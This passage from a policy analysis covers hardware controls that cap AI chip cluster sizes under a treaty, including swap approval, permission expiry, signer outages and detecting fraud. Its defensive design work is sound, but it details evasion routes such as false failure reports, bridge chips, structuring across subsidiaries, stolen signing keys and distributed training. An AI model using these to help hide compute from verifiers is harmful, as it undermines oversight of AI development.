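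Keeping a locked group running after a failure is therefore worth more than getting permissions signed faster. *ReviveMoE* makes the same case for ordinary clusters, where vendor repairs are slow and recovery methods work better if they do not need the hardware back quickly. An extreme example is Natick, Microsoft's sealed underwater data centre. Nobody could replace a failed server during its two-year deployment, so software moved the work to healthy ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed. At the 5 per cent annual rate assumed for AI chips, a locked group would lose about a tenth of its chips in two years.

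#### Rentals and moves

Cloud providers can plan most reallocations. In the earlier example, 100 customers at a time each rented 96 chips for two weeks, so about seven rentals began each day. If each rental's chips sat idle for a day while the provider waited for permission, about 680 chips, or nearly 1 per cent of the fleet, would be idle at any time. A provider could avoid this by applying for permission when the customer booked. Customers who want chips within the hour would have to fit into an existing group.

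Moving hardware takes days, and the owner can arrange the departure well ahead. Approval on arrival is more urgent because the whole group sits idle until it receives its new list. If every group in the fleet moved once in five years, a one-day wait on arrival would idle 0.05 per cent of the fleet on average.

These costs suggest that a signer should aim to answer within a few hours when a failure has stopped a group, within a day for other repairs and arrivals, and within several days for planned regrouping.

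### Four ways to approve a swap

A signer could review each swap before it happens, or let some go ahead and review them later. No published study appears to compare these options for locked groups, so the four designs here adapt ideas from related proposals. In all four, the chips themselves still enforce the size limit.

With **live approval**, the signer reviews every request before the swap. The operator waits minutes if software can make the decision, or perhaps a day if a person has to examine the evidence. All swaps stop if the signer goes offline.

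**Advance permission for named spares.** The signer approves a particular spare before any chip fails. Offline licensing, one form of operating licence for chips, uses a similar idea. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes licences that each name one chip and have a number higher than any that chip has used before. Ideally, a chip could store several licences so that it would not have to stop between them.

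A locked group is harder to prepare for because the signer does not know which chip will fail. With 72 chips and one spare, there are 72 possible new lists. At 16 kilobytes each, the permissions for these lists take up about 1.2 megabytes. A second spare, used after the first, adds 2,628 possible lists for the second swap, or another 42 megabytes. Signing a rule that chip 73 may replace any one chip on list 7 would be simpler. The owner would name the failed chip, and each remaining chip would work out the new list for itself.

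An owner might then tell different parts of the group that different chips have failed. This would not create an oversized group, because chips with different lists do not connect.

Petrie warns that owners could stockpile licences, and suggests that regulators issue more only after receiving proof that the old ones have been used. The signer could likewise approve another named spare only after receiving evidence about the chip that the last one replaced. The number of unreviewed swaps could then never exceed the number of named spares. Ninety spares would cover the example fleet's failures in 99 per cent of weeks. If the fleet were divided equally among ten sites, each site would need 14, or 140 in total.

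Under a local allowance, a secure device at the site signs a limited number of swaps, and the signer renews the allowance after an audit. *Resourced Authority* notes that a budget enforced on the device has to be in units the hardware can measure. The device could count swaps, but it cannot tell how many are genuine repairs.

An allowance shared across the fleet can permit far fewer unreviewed swaps than a separate one for each group. Allowing every group one swap a week would permit 1,000 unreviewed swaps across the fleet, and about two groups a week would still need more than one. A shared allowance of 90 swaps a week would be enough in 99 per cent of weeks. But a thief who extracted the device's key could sign swaps without counting them against the allowance.

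With **temporary membership**, the owner admits a replacement at once, but the replacement's membership lapses after, say, three days unless the signer confirms it. If it lapses, the chips should drop only the replacement and continue as a group of 71. About 30 replacements would normally be awaiting confirmation, but a dishonest owner could create many more. If the chips allowed only one unconfirmed member per group, there could be at most 1,000.

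| Design | Delay | Most unreviewed swaps in the example fleet | If the signer goes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | Minutes to a day | 0 | Swaps stop immediately |
| 90 named spares | Minutes | 90 | Swaps continue for about nine days |
| Shared allowance of 90 | Minutes | 90 | Swaps continue for about nine days |
| Temporary membership, one per group | Minutes | 1,000 | New chips drop out after three days |

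Named spares look best for repairs. They are as fast as a local allowance, and the signer has already checked the incoming chip, leaving only the failure report to review. Live approval suits regrouping, which involves more working chips and is seldom urgent.

### How long a list should last

Expiry gives the signer lasting control. A chip's owner decides which messages reach it and could block an order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. A membership list with an expiry time works the same way.

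Petrie and Aarne describe the resulting trade-off for flexHEG. Each licence would specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run, so a new rule would become compulsory when the chip needs its next licence. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would speed up rule changes, but operators would have to renew more often. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests starting with short licence lifetimes, such as one month, so that developers can fix early bugs quickly. Lifetimes could grow as the firmware became more stable and shrink again if AI development sped up.

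Renewing early protects against outages. The table assumes that all 1,000 groups in the example fleet renew their lists halfway through each list's life.

| List lifetime | Renewals a year | Longest delay to a new rule | Outage that every group can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 730,000 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 104,000 | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 24,000 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 8,100 | 90 days | 45 days |

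Software can handle the renewals, but installing new firmware may take much longer. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that Meta's regular maintenance system took about 60 days to update the firmware on 90 per cent of its network cards, and more than 120 days to update the last ones. A more targeted system reached 90 per cent in about four weeks. Updates were delayed partly because a single machine under repair could block the update for healthy machines in the same enclosure.

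If AI chips took as long, a 30-day deadline for new firmware would leave about a tenth of an honest operator's fleet, or 7,200 chips in the example, unable to renew. The signer should therefore publish new firmware well before making it compulsory, except when it fixes a dangerous flaw. Thirty-day lists with several months' notice of ordinary firmware changes would be a reasonable starting point.

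The expiry time should also run on a calendar clock. Petrie's design instead limits use by counting clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, about a week of use at 1.7 billion cycles per second. An owner could leave the chip idle and use the unused cycles months later, after the rules had changed.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, but it is unclear how much protected memory is left for recording used licences. In 2026, Ansari cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms still lack functional prototypes, so operators have no practical experience of renewing such licences at scale.

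### Sites without internet access

Some owners keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. A permission is a small signed file, so these owners can bring it in by any channel, including on a disc. Petrie suggests that owners collect the identities of their disconnected chips and send the list to the regulator by email or through a web portal.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A signer could use it to send renewals into the site every day without creating a way for secrets to leave. This removes most of the burden of short list lifetimes.

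Swaps are harder because the signer also needs information from the site. Live approval requires signed replies from the chips, and a data diode that only lets data in blocks them. Replies from 72 chips, each with both of the recommended signatures, would total about 340 kilobytes. Security staff could check the file and carry it out on a disc. If a courier left once a week, a request would wait three and a half days on average before the signer saw it.

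Named spares avoid that wait because the site could fit one immediately, then send the evidence out with the weekly courier and receive permission for another spare through the diode. A site with 100 groups would have about seven failures a week, so the 14 spares calculated above would normally be enough if the signer reviewed the evidence promptly.

Chips at such sites also need protected counters. Without them, a chip would have to query the signer at every startup, and the query could not leave through the diode.

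### When the signer does not answer

A chip cannot distinguish a power failure at the signer's office from a deliberate refusal, because in both cases no valid renewal arrives. An owner can also block renewals by cutting the connection, so an outage should never allow a group to add chips that the signer has not approved. When a list expires, the chips can either stop, keep the old list or shrink the group.

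#### Stopping

The simplest response is for chips to stop working when permission does not arrive in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this for smuggled chips, which could disable themselves when a licence expires. It is also the basic flexHEG response to an expired update.

Accidents do more damage when lists expire quickly. Suppose lists last seven days and are renewed halfway through, and the signer goes offline for a week. Groups begin stopping after three and a half days, and all of them have stopped by the end of the week, so the fleet loses about a quarter of the week's work. With 30-day lists, a week-long outage stops no group, although repairs may have to wait.

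Longer lists only delay the effect of a deliberate refusal. With 30-day lists, the first groups stop after 15 days and the last after 30. The danger is greatest if several states must all sign. As *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out, a state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's.

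#### Keeping the old list

If chips keep using an expired list indefinitely, neither an accident nor a refusal stops any work. But the expiry time then has no effect, and the signer cannot enforce a lower size limit or act against an operator that has cheated, because the operator can carry on with the old list.

A signed extension, which any one of several signers could grant, is safer. But a single state might then publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Attestation would expose some of the chips still running under the old rule, but the state could claim that others had been lost in transit and run them at a secret site.

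Requiring a majority of signers makes it harder to extend permissions secretly, but it also makes it easier for signers to withhold approval until their demands are met. With three signers, for example, two can refuse together and make demands of the third. A signer that approves only because it fears a shutdown provides little oversight, so the threshold should be low enough that permissions for unchanged lists can still be extended during an ordinary political dispute.

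#### Shrinking the group

Petrie and colleagues' minimum entitlement offers a compromise by letting small clusters keep working without a licence. In a locked group, the signer could approve a set of smaller lists along with the main one. When the main list expired, a group of 72 chips might divide into nine groups of eight, with slow connections between them. Trained models that fit on eight chips would keep running, while training across all 72 would stop.

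After an accidental outage, customers would keep many of their services. If the signer deliberately refused permission, it could still halt large training runs but would have less power to cause wider harm. A justified refusal would still have some effect, because an operator that had cheated would lose the use of its large groups.

The right minimum is hard to choose because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a generous one weakens the controls and a very low one is almost the same as having none. Also, no one can force owners to update a permanent entitlement, so a flaw in it might never be fixed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects this feature to be very challenging in early devices.

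The best response probably combines the three. Chips would keep their list until it expired, accept an extension from an alternative signer, and shrink to small groups only if no extension arrived. Early chips without a secure small-group mode would have to stop instead, so they would need lists that last longer and more than one party able to renew them.

Some people might want AI development to stop when permission is refused. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the view that work with potentially existential consequences should need the consent of all major stakeholders. The veto could apply to chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished models kept a minimum entitlement. This would protect hospitals and businesses from a political deadlock, provided that owners could not use the chips that run finished models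 for training.

#### Clearing the backlog

Under live approval, a week-long outage would leave the example fleet with 69 repairs waiting. Clearing them would take another four weeks if the signer could review 25 per cent more requests than usually arrive, or one week if it could review twice as many as usually arrive. The signer should process renewals first, since an expired list affects a whole group and a delayed repair may affect only one chip.

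## How re-pairing could be abused to build oversized clusters

An owner who wants more computing power than the rules allow could get it without breaking into a chip if a signer approves the wrong change. Each chip rejects a list longer than the size limit, so no single permission can create an oversized group. But a dishonest request can free working chips that inspectors believe are dead, or join groups that should be separate. No published study appears to examine abuse of re-pairing in detail. The cases here follow from the permission system described earlier, and the figures are calculated for the example fleet of 72,000 chips in 1,000 groups.

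### False failure reports

The simplest abuse is to report a working chip as dead, fit the replacement and keep both. The extra chip belongs to no group, so it can only run small models by itself. But once an owner has collected 72 of these chips, one fraudulent list could turn them into a full group that inspectors do not know about.

If the old chip counts against the operator's allowance until evidence of its retirement arrives, the abuse brings no gain unless the owner also fakes that evidence.

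Large-scale fraud also needs accomplices. To make 720 false reports a year, technicians would have to remove two working chips a day and record them as broken. Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would extend this model to violations of chip export rules. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification. Both measures are simple and have precedents, but they depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and a scheme that hides a few chips a month might involve only one technician.

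### One chip in two groups

Overlap between groups is more serious, because it defeats the size limit without adding any chips. Suppose two groups have 72 chips each and one chip is on both lists. Both lists pass the length check, but the shared chip can pass data between the groups, so the connected set has 72 + 72 − 1 = 143 chips, almost twice the limit. If ten such groups formed a chain, each sharing one chip with the next, the connected set would have 711 chips.

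A single shared chip can carry enough data to matter. NVIDIA's rack gives each GPU 100 GB/s on the ordinary network. At that speed, the chip could send an update for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model in 20 seconds, compared with 33 minutes under the 1 GB/s cap.

Chips that run genuine firmware prevent this if they open links only to partners with an identical list. An overlap therefore requires a signer to approve two lists that name the same chip, and someone to compromise that chip so that it uses both. The signer can avoid approving both lists by checking that no other current list includes the chip. This check must cover lists signed by other countries' authorities, so the registries must be linked.

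Compromised chips are a particular problem for locked groups. An owner would have to compromise every device to evade most other hardware controls, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge and carry averaged adjustments between clusters. Ansari argues that physical attacks on chips do not scale, because even a state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of them one by one, but a bridge would need only a few. Baker and colleagues' network taps, separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips, could reveal such a bridge without relying on the chips' own firmware.

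If someone copied a chip's secret key, two devices in different groups could use the same identity, and the registry would count them as one chip. If every chip numbered its signed receipts, the two devices would eventually produce different receipts with the same number, which would reveal the copy. The signer could also send fresh random numbers to both groups at the same time and check whether the same identity replied from each.

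### Small changes that add up

Approval rules are often lenient about small changes, so an owner has a reason to split a large change into small ones. Suppose a national authority may use one permission to replace up to four chips, but needs the treaty body's signature to regroup chips. The authority could use 18 permissions to replace all 72 chips in a group and present the complete regrouping as a series of repairs.

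To stop this, each chip could also compare the new list with its list from 90 days earlier. A group in the example fleet averages 0.9 replacements over that period, and only about one group in 3,000 would need more than five. A limit of five changes in 90 days would therefore rarely block honest repairs, as long as technicians replace single chips rather than whole trays.

An owner could also spread the changes among several companies. Ansari describes a similar tactic called "structuring", a term from money laundering, in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. An owner of locked groups could divide its fleet among subsidiaries, each with a plausible number of failures. The registry should therefore record who ultimately controls each company and add up the failures across companies under the same control.

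### Emergency allowances

Advance approvals let repairs continue while the signer is unreachable, but an owner could use them for false repairs. With 90 named spares, the owner of the example fleet could release 90 working chips, more than one full group, before anyone reviewed a fault report.

The signer can hold the total at 90 by waiting for evidence about the old chips before it issues more spares. If it issued another 90 every week without waiting, the owner could make 4,680 unreviewed swaps a year, more than the 3,600 failures expected across the fleet.

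An owner could also fake an emergency by cutting its own connection to the signer, so the signer should audit any owner that reports an outage nobody else noticed.

### Corrupt signers and stolen keys

A corrupt signer, or a thief with the signer's key, could approve false reports, return retired chips to service or put one chip on two lists. Neither could exceed the size limit stored in the chips' firmware unless the same key also signs firmware. If it does, they could issue an update that raises the limit or removes the check, so different people should hold separate keys for re-pairing and firmware.

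Requiring several signatures increases the number of people who must collude, but the owner's signature does not help, because the owner is probably an accomplice. A thief can use a stolen key until the chips stop trusting it. An owner who benefits from the theft will block any message that revokes the key, so expiry is more reliable than revocation. If a national authority's certificate lasts three months, a key stolen at a random time is useful for about six weeks on average. With one-week certificates, this falls to three and a half days.

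Someone still has to discover the theft, and a public log of permissions would help. Chained digests, like those in Caliptra's record of firmware changes, would expose any attempt to delete or alter an old entry. Web browsers use similar logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. If chips accepted a permission only with signed proof that it was in the log, a thief would have to publish every fraudulent list. The real signer could then search the log for permissions it never issued, and other states could look for chips on two lists.

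Whoever runs the log could show different versions to different people, so several states should keep copies and compare the latest digests. At a million permissions a year and 16 kilobytes each, the worldwide log would grow by only 16 gigabytes a year. Privacy is harder to protect, because even if a fixed pseudonym for each chip exposed duplicates without naming the owner, patterns in the log might still identify the largest clusters. The log also cannot be used to check whether a fault report is true.

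### Regrouping chips in turn

Regrouping can undermine the limit even when every list is valid. Suppose two groups of 72 chips train separate copies of a model on different data. After a day, the owner gets permission to swap one chip between them. A GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140, so each swapped chip can carry a complete copy of its old group's model to its new group. Each group averages the copy it receives with its own and continues training. If the owner repeats this every day, 144 chips work on one model although no group ever has more than 72. A larger fleet could pass copies through many groups in the same way.

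Regrouping is a slow way to communicate. Under the 1 GB/s cap, the owner could send the same 140 GB over the ordinary network in 140 seconds, without asking anyone. Regrouping is worth the trouble only if the cap is much lower or the groups have no outside connection. At 10 MB/s, for example, the transfer would take almost four hours.

Passing a single model from one group to the next is less of a concern. Only one group works on it at a time, so training is no faster than if the model had stayed with one group. The transfers would matter if a rule also limited how much computation each group could put into a model.

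Chips could erase their memory whenever they accept a new list. This would prevent an incoming chip from bringing a model with it, and would disrupt honest owners little, because training jobs regularly save their progress and can reload it. With 3.6 replacements per group a year, an hour of reloading each time would take up 0.04 per cent of the year. But the saved copies would remain, and an owner could load one into another group from a shared drive, or by carrying the drive across the building.

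Limiting how often a group can exchange working chips would be more effective. The limit has to apply to the group, because an owner could get around a waiting period for each chip by moving a different one every day. With one exchange every 30 days, groups could rarely combine their work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined updates from separate sites about every 21 minutes in *Covenant-72B*, some 2,000 times as often. Copies of a model drift apart when they train separately, so averaging them once a month would probably achieve much less.

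### What failure statistics can reveal

A signer could look for operators that report too many failures. If failures are independent, the yearly total in the example fleet follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3,600 and a standard deviation of 60, the square root of the mean. An honest operator would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations, or 180 reports, in only about one year in 700. But if the signer investigated only totals above 3,780, an operator could make 180 false reports a year and still have an even chance of avoiding investigation.

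*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google study of training on unreliable hardware, also uses a Poisson distribution to simulate chip failures. This is a reasonable starting point, but real failures can cluster, such as when a production batch is faulty or cooling fails. An honest operator's failure count would then vary more than the distribution predicts, making false reports easier to hide.

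Uncertainty about the true failure rate is a bigger problem. If the signer cannot tell whether 5 or 6 per cent of chips fail each year, an operator can hide 720 false reports, enough for ten groups. The table compares this with other sources of error.

| What hides the false reports | False reports a year | Equivalent groups of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation across the whole fleet | 180 | 2.5 |
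| Random variation if ten companies each own a tenth of the fleet and the signer checks them separately | 570 | 7.9 |
| A 5 per cent failure rate that the signer believes could be 6 per cent | 720 | 10 |
| Meta's interruption rate, mistaken for a replacement rate | 9,000 | 125 |

The last row uses Rahman's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which is based on the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. At that rate, the example fleet would have about 12,600 failures a year. Interruptions greatly outnumber replacements, so a signer who used this figure as a replacement rate would accept 9,000 false reports.

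Even 720 chips are a substantial resource. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research model whose initial training was due to finish on 1 December 2026. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 GB200 racks (792 chips) for about three months and takes about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is almost three times the training limit in the draft treaty. The hidden chips could not simply copy this run, because they would first need valid lists or broken locks, and Marin's racks have no bandwidth cap.

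#### Independent failure data

Better data would narrow the uncertainty about the failure rate. If a chipmaker published replacement counts for a million chips of one model, and 5 per cent failed in a year, the measured average would be accurate to within 0.07 percentage points at three standard deviations. In the example fleet, the remaining error could hide only about 50 false reports, on top of the 180 that random variation can hide.

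However, a site's normal failure rate can differ from the average because chips vary in age, temperature and workload. Meta's technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in one research cluster as in another. An honest operator with hot, heavily used machines could look suspicious, while a dishonest one with well-cooled machines could add false failure reports without exceeding the average. Operators that supply the data could also inflate the average, so the signer should check some of the data against repair records and returned parts.

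#### Inspecting removed chips

Inspecting removed chips is a far more sensitive way to detect false failure reports than counting the total number of reports. If 180 of 3,780 reports are false, an inspector who checks the removed chips for about 95 randomly chosen reports has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. If 720 of 4,320 are false, about 26 checks give the same chance. This assumes the inspector can recognise a false report, which might show up as a missing chip, a working chip or a dead chip with the wrong identity.

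One working chip among the returns does not prove fraud, because technicians sometimes replace good parts by mistake. A missing chip is more suspicious, and several missing from the same site would justify checking every replacement there. Failure statistics are therefore most useful for choosing which sites to inspect. A public log would make those statistics easier to compare, because anyone could count each operator's permissions without relying on its own summary.

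### Training over slow links

Even perfect control over re-pairing may not stop large training runs. If separate groups can train together over slow connections, an owner could use all 1,000 lawful groups in the example fleet to train one model, without false reports, shared chips or changes to any group's list.

O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training to weaken cluster limits more than it weakens licensing or location checks. Ansari warns that the physical visibility of frontier training, on which much of AI hardware governance depends, could erode within a decade. Ansari also cites a warning that restrictions on chip networking are increasingly questionable, because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites.

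#### How the methods work

*Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, states that ordinary large-scale training assumes fast connections in a fixed layout, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Newer methods relax all of these assumptions.

In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the overall change. If the groups share every 30 steps instead of every step, they send a thirtieth of the data. A later version sends the change in pieces while training continues, which also lowers the peak demand on the connection.

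Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups train without waiting for one another. A central program combines updates as soon as a minimum number of groups have reported, and a group that falls behind catches up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, 16 loosely connected groups spent 86 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 40 per cent for a single tightly connected cluster. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. This tolerance of failures would also make enforcement harder, because a run could continue after a signer let one group's list expire.

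Covenant-72B shows that a similar approach works over ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, most with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them after every 20 minutes of computation. With download speeds of 500 megabits per second (Mb/s) and upload speeds of 110 Mb/s, each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did worse on some other tests than Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6 per cent on MMLU and was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

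The 1 GB/s cap from the BIS proposal equals 8,000 Mb/s, more than 70 times the upload speed in the Covenant run, so it would hardly affect this kind of training.

#### How far it could scale

Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. Its training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a fifth of Marin's total. Rahman uses a simulator to estimate what larger runs would need if each site had the computing power of at most 16 H100s and the owner had about two years. With connections of 100 Mb/s, 101 sites with $91 million of hardware could match the training computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

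These results rely on large extrapolations. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments that used models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model, and considers the figures above 10<sup>26</sup> operations especially uncertain. Rahman is more confident that distributed training can exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules.

Locked groups could be better suited to such a run than the small sites in the simulator. Ten groups of 72 GB200 chips have about the same total computing power as the 101 sites, and each group has six times the memory of one site. Each group could therefore hold a larger model, and the run would have fewer copies to combine.

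#### Delay and cost

Group limits can still slow development. At the rate of the Marin run, a single locked group would take 33 months to do what 11 racks do in three months, and about a century to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An owner that wants to go faster has to combine groups and accept the losses.

Rahman estimates that distributed training over 100 Mb/s connections costs about three times as much as centralised training. The model may also be worse than its computing budget suggests. In the GPT-4 example, each site's limited memory forces the owner to train a relatively small model for too long, and the resulting model is only as good as one trained centrally with about a third of the computation.

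A state would probably accept these costs, even if a company might not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run split among 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Even if that cost 30 per cent more than a centralised run, it would be well within the budget of a state that wanted to violate an agreement.

The penalty depends heavily on bandwidth. The table gives Rahman's estimates of the cheapest hardware for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

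| Connection at each site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 300 Mb/s | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mb/s | $13 million |

Rahman rejects limits on internet connections because authorities cannot audit every customer, and an owner with expensive chips can easily pay for a faster line. A cap inside the chip would not have this weakness. Rahman writes that the fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo needs, but that is true only if the cap is far below 1 GB/s.

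A cap of 30 Mb/s would be a plausible compromise for groups that mainly run finished models. A group of 72 chips needs about 23 Mb/s at the output rate assumed earlier, 10,000 tokens a second per chip. Rahman estimates that reducing the connection from 1,000 to 30 Mb/s makes the training run nine times as expensive. The increase would differ for locked groups, which are much larger than the simulated sites. The cap would also rule out legitimate work that sends large files, such as video generation.

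*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests other responses if developers can train dangerous models across individually permitted clusters. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their maximum size or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs. Lowering the maximum size would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but Rahman expects this to fail because cluster owners can encrypt and disguise their traffic.

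Rahman proposes requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would make a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations about 50 per cent more expensive and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. A group of 72 GB200 chips has more than ten times that much memory, so its owner would have to register it, but registration alone would not limit what it could train. A signer could limit a locked group's memory as well as its number of chips, and check both limits whenever an owner replaces old chips with newer ones.
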